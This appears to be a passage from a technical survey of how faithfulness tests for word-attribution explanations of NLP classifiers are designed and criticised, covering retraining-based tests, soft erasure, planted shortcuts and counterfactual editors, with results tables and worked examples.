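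The published tests don't show how often MCal hides real effects of missing input. On brain scans, MCal lowered both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which Sridhar and colleagues interpret as better explanations and a more robust model. But a correction that restored the original prediction regardless of what was missing would also lower both measures. Counterfactual training instead raised LIME's sufficiency score on SNLI from 20.00 to 27.08, and Hase and colleagues consider the new scores more trustworthy.

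A more direct test would use texts whose decisive words are known, such as those with planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' experiments. At each removal rate, researchers could remove the planted token from some texts and only ordinary words from others. A good correction would restore the original prediction when only ordinary words were missing, but leave the prediction uncertain when the planted token was missing.

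## Testing explanations when the test also removes words

Most faithfulness tests remove the top-scored words and measure how far the output falls, so they need a rule for removing words, as the explanations do. If both use the same rule, the test partly repeats the calculation that produced the scores. Researchers have tried to avoid this by retraining the model, removing only part of each word, planting words whose importance they know, or having another model rewrite the text.

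### One review under two tests

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "A film worth seeing, 8/10" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation scores each word by deleting it, and another by replacing it with words suggested by a language model.

| Word | Output if deleted | Score | Average output if replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worth | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
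| seeing | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 8/10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The first explanation, which deletes words, ranks "worth" highest because deleting it breaks the sentence, while deleting "8/10" still leaves a clear recommendation. The second explanation uses a language model to replace words. It ranks "8/10" highest because the model usually restores "worth", but a substitute for "8/10" such as "4/10" contradicts the recommendation.

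A test then removes the top word of each ranking. The first explanation scores higher than the second if the test deletes the word (0.35 against 0.04) but lower if it replaces the word (0.05 against 0.30), even though the classifier and the rankings are the same in both tests.

When the test removes a single word, no ranking can beat a leave-one-out ranking made with the same removal rule. When it removes more words, using the same rule helps but doesn't guarantee a win. Suppose that deleting "worth" and "seeing" leaves "A film, 8/10" with a score of 0.80, while deleting "8/10" and "worth" leaves "A film seeing" with 0.45. The second explanation then wins the deletion test, because its deletions lower the score by 0.45 rather than 0.10. On real classifiers, Pham and colleagues found that the matching method usually won, with deletion and with BERT substitutes.

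A matching test can still show whether a method that takes little compute, such as one based on gradients, predicts the effect of deleting words. But it can't show whether deletion was the right change to measure.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in which the model learns from altered inputs before anyone measures its accuracy on them:

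1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scored pixels in each image with a constant colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after replacing random pixels. The lower the accuracy, the better the attributions.

Three popular methods seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues tested the original network: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients). After retraining, all three did worse than random choice on three image collections, at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random choice.

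A fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held information the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or the remaining ones may have held the same information.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the gaps themselves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are an extra cue. The positions of missing words can also be a cue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results, but blurriness is a property of images, so that finding doesn't carry over directly to words.

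The main objection is still that ROAR tests different networks from the one that produced the explanation. It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some for a variant that keeps the top-scored pixels, and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total.

### Recomputing the scores at each step

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and tried to solve the problem of repeated information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model might rely on "great" alone, so a faithful explanation would give "liked" a low score. Once "great" is masked, a retrained model can use "liked" instead, and its accuracy stays high even though the explanation was right.

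Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model and then recomputes the scores with the new model. "Liked" should now rank near the top, so the next step masks it. This repeats until every token is masked. They mask tokens instead of deleting them because a text's length can be a clue to its label.

To summarise the results in one number, they compare the accuracy curve for an explanation with the curve for random masking. Let $p_i$ be the accuracy at step $i$ when the explanation chooses the tokens, $r_i$ the accuracy when they are random, and $r_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy when every token is masked. With equal steps, the measure is

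$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \big[(r_i - p_i) + (r_{i+1} - p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \big[(r_i - r_{\text{all}}) + (r_{i+1} - r_{\text{all}})\big]}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 90%, 70% and 50% when none, half and all of the tokens are masked at random, and 90%, 60% and 50% when they are masked according to the explanation. The numerator is 10 + 10 = 20 and the denominator is 60 + 20 = 80, which gives a score of 25%. A score of zero means the explanation did no better than random choice.

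The table shows some of their results for RoBERTa. The bAbI tasks are artificial reading-comprehension exercises.

| Dataset | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| SST | 26.1% | 18.6% | 32.9% |
| SNLI | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8% | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

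Integrated gradients came first on the three natural datasets and last on the three artificial ones. Its score also depended on the model. On SNLI, it scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9% with an older recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method can be recommended in general, and that users need to test methods on their own task and model.

A good explanation can get a negative score, because masking can reveal the label. If an explanation identifies "bad" as evidence for a negative label, the test masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, such as those that say "not bad". A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means the review is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

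They also checked the test on Hooker and colleagues' simulation. When they ranked the features by the weights of a linear model, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first. But the fitted model also depends on the other 12 features, so the check doesn't show that the test identifies what the original model used.

The computation needed for Recursive ROAR is a serious obstacle to testing perturbation-based explanations, because it requires scores for every text at every step. Madsen and colleagues consider this infeasible for SHAP. They also expect difficulties with large language models, which are hard to fine-tune repeatedly. In their later work on masked fine-tuning, they follow the same recursive procedure without retraining, because the model has already learned to handle masks.

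### Removing part of each vector

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove words only partially. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats all the top-ranked words alike, so two explanations that choose the same words get the same result even if their scores differ. Their "soft erasure" sets random elements of every token's vector to zero, with more zeros for tokens with higher scores.

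Let $u_i$ be the vector of token $i$ and $a_i$ its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For soft comprehensiveness, the altered vector is

$$u_i' = u_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1 - a_i),$$

where each $e_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $1 - a_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists element by element. A token with a score of 0.7 loses about 70% of its elements, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. Soft sufficiency keeps elements with probability $a_i$ instead.

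Zhao and Aletras judge a test by how often a real explanation does better on it than random scores for the same text. They use five attribution methods, four datasets and BERT-generation models.

| Test | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions were significantly better, but their scores are low. Without ties, choosing between the two explanations at random would score about 0.5. Ties may partly explain the low scores, because both tests count any rise in confidence as zero. If neither explanation lowers the model's confidence, both get zero and the real one doesn't score higher. Even so, 0.529 is weak support for using soft comprehensiveness to choose between two good explanations.

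Soft erasure still depends on a rule for removing information. BERT's training sets a small share of the elements in its embeddings to zero, so light erasure is somewhat similar to what happens in training, but erasing most of a vector's elements isn't. The results also depend on how each method's scores are scaled to fit between 0 and 1, since larger scores remove more of the text.

Zhao and Aletras also divide the fall in confidence by the fall when every vector is set to zero. Suppose that soft erasure lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.70. If the all-zero input scores 0.50, the result is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. If it scores 0.80, the result is 0.20/0.10 = 2. So the model's output for a completely unfamiliar input can quadruple the result. The division doesn't change which explanation scores best on a single text, but it affects averages over many texts.

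The methods also ranked differently under the two tests. DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for an all-zero input, beat random scores in 56.1% of comparisons under soft comprehensiveness, the best result of the five methods, but in only 37.2% under ordinary comprehensiveness, the second worst. Its all-zero reference resembles the zeros in the soft test, so this could be another case of a method matching its test. But integrated gradients used the same reference and reached only 51.6%, so the match can't be the whole explanation.

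*Noiser* (2025) uses both soft measures on large language models and adds them together to get a single faithfulness score.

### Planting a known cause

Bastings and colleagues test an explanation by counting how many of its top-ranked tokens were planted shortcuts. This test removes no words, so no explanation can share a removal rule with it. A shared rule therefore can't explain why the best placeholder differed between integrated gradients and LIME.

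Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the alternatives to ROAR that they review. But they object that a model may behave very differently on texts with planted tokens than on ordinary texts, so the test shows only whether a method can find a known shortcut. A method that reliably finds a planted token could still misjudge "not" and "bad" in an ordinary review, where the words interact and nobody knows the correct scores. The test also depends only on the ranking, so it can't detect scores that are too large or too small.

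### Counting the changes needed to flip a prediction

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also use their trained editors to test faithfulness. A faithful explanation, they argue, should identify words whose replacement changes the prediction quickly. Their test has three steps:

1. Train an editor. They hide 5% to 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and fine-tune a language model to restore each original text, given its label and the remaining words.
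2. Mask the top-scored 10% of tokens in a new text. Give the editor the label that the tested model considers second most likely, and let it fill the gaps.
3. Run the tested model on the edited text. If the prediction hasn't changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The table shows results for the fine-tuned Gemma-2b on 200 SST-2 sentences. The editor is the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. "Erasure" is leave-one-out with a zero vector. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because sentences that never flip count as 50%.

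| Method | Mean share masked | Predictions flipped | Mean share masked where the prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 26% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 56.5% | 24% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 23% |
| Random | 44.6% | 22.5% | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 27% |

The means understate the gap between the methods. Gradient norm needed about 11 points less masking than random choice, but it flipped three times as many predictions. The methods needed similar amounts of masking when a prediction did flip, but random masking probably succeeded only on the easiest sentences.

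KernelSHAP did no better than random choice here. Integrated gradients did slightly worse, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it with only five steps, compared with 300 in Aghababaei and colleagues' study. A more accurate calculation might have done better.

The methods also had less of an advantage on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b. On SST-2 with the same editor, erasure had the best mean, 40.8%, compared with 44.8% for random choice. On AG-News, no method consistently beat random choice.

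### Whether the order of methods holds up

The results on SST-2 were stable across three editors. With the fine-tuned model, the mean for gradient norm was between 32% and 35%, and the mean for random choice was between 44% and 46%.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then repeated the test with deletion, an unknown-word token, a mask token and attention masking instead of the editors. For each text, they ranked the attribution methods by how much masking each needed, and measured how closely the rankings from different removal rules agreed. All seven rules gave similar rankings with the fine-tuned model. With the instruction-tuned model, the three editors still agreed with one another, but the other rules produced low correlations.

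They attribute the disagreement to out-of-distribution inputs, which fits the much higher rates they measured for those rules on the instruction-tuned model. But agreement between editors doesn't show that their ranking is correct. All three learned the same task in the same way, and two belong to the same family of models, so they could share a bias. The rankings are also coarse, because each text has only five possible levels of masking and for many texts the prediction never flips.

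On the fine-tuned model, at least, the seven rules agreed closely enough that someone who only wanted to find the best attribution method would have reached a similar conclusion with any of them.

### What the editor contributes

An editor can flip a prediction by adding new evidence, even if the masked words had no influence on the original prediction. Suppose a classifier labels "The film opens in Paris and charms throughout" positive because of "charms". If an explanation wrongly ranks "in Paris" as most important, the editor could replace those words to produce "The film opens terribly and charms throughout" and perhaps flip the label. The explanation would then score well for finding a place where criticism fits easily.

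Random masking shows how often an editor succeeds without a useful explanation. It flipped 22.5% of predictions in the table above. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was the editor for the instruction-tuned model on IMDB, random masking flipped 55.5% of predictions and erasure flipped 46.0%. But erasure did better on the mean share of tokens masked, at 43.8% against 45.8%, so which method did better depends on the measure used.

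Gradient norm may also do well because it resembles the test. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token, and the editor searches for changes to those tokens that alter the output. An explanation based on deletion measures the effect of removing a token, so it could be accurate and still score poorly on this test.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model. As a control, the editor could refill the same gaps with text that supports the original label. If the prediction still flipped often, the rewriting itself would be affecting the result. It would also help to compare several explanations at the same number of masked tokens and to check how much sentiment the editor added at each position.

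### Evidence that the filler makes no difference

Some papers justify their method of removing words by citing evidence that the choice doesn't matter. Amara and colleagues replace removed words with ellipses when they test the faithfulness of ConceptX, and they say that earlier work found no significant difference between deleting words and replacing them with default tokens or random words.

The earlier paper, *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024), introduced a method that uses a sentence's grammar to decide which combinations of words to test. Its main text reports "minimal differences" between ways of removing words. But the detailed comparison covers only attention masking and random tokens from the vocabulary, not deletion or ellipses, and it reports no significance test.

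For Mistral 7B, the two rules gave similar results. For GPT-2, the explanations looked slightly less faithful with random tokens. Amara and colleagues say this is because a random word can change the meaning of the words around it. For both models, the attribution methods ranked in the same order under either rule. This supports the narrower claim that these two fillers led to the same ranking of methods when the output was the next token of a short sentence.

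ConceptX compares complete answers from chat models, where the choice of filler could matter more. An average over many prompts can also stay the same while the results for individual prompts change. One advantage of ellipses in this test is that neither TokenSHAP nor any variant of ConceptX uses them to compute its scores, so they don't obviously favour one method.

In the SyntaxShap experiments, the choice of model mattered far more than the filler. One measure was how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens fell in total when only half the words were kept, with lower scores being better. On a collection of general statements, leave-one-out scored 0.257 for GPT-2, compared with 0.572 for random choice. For Mistral 7B, it scored 0.760, slightly worse than random choice at 0.711.

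### What a test should report

*DMDIntel*, from August 2026, ranks tokens by patterns in a model's internal states, replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace and measures the fall in accuracy and confidence. The main text doesn't explain why whitespace was used, state how many tokens were replaced or include a random ranking for comparison.

The results are hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison. On negative reviews, for example, masking lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B by 12.18 to 13.68 points for the three methods compared. Masking random words might have lowered it by two points or by twelve. The paper says that its method consistently came first or second, but in its own table the method comes last of the three in four of the nine accuracy comparisons.

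Another of its tests counts how many of the top-ranked tokens GPT-4.1 also identified as important. This measures plausibility, since GPT-4.1 had no access to the tested models' internal states.

Readers need the following information to interpret a test that alters text:

- The removal rule behind each explanation and the one in the test, including the exact filler and the share of words removed.
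- The result for a random ranking under the same rule, with the variation across texts and repeated runs.
- The behaviour of the tested model on the altered texts, such as its accuracy after random removal or the likelihood it assigns to them.
- Whether the tested model is the one that produced the explanation or a retrained copy.
- The treatment of ties and of texts whose prediction never changes.
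- For tests with an editor, how it was trained and how often it flips the prediction from random positions.

A paper that compares explanations made with different removal rules should test each explanation under every rule. If one explanation scores best under all the rules, a match between its own rule and the test's can't explain its success. If each scores best only under its own rule, the results don't show which is most faithful.
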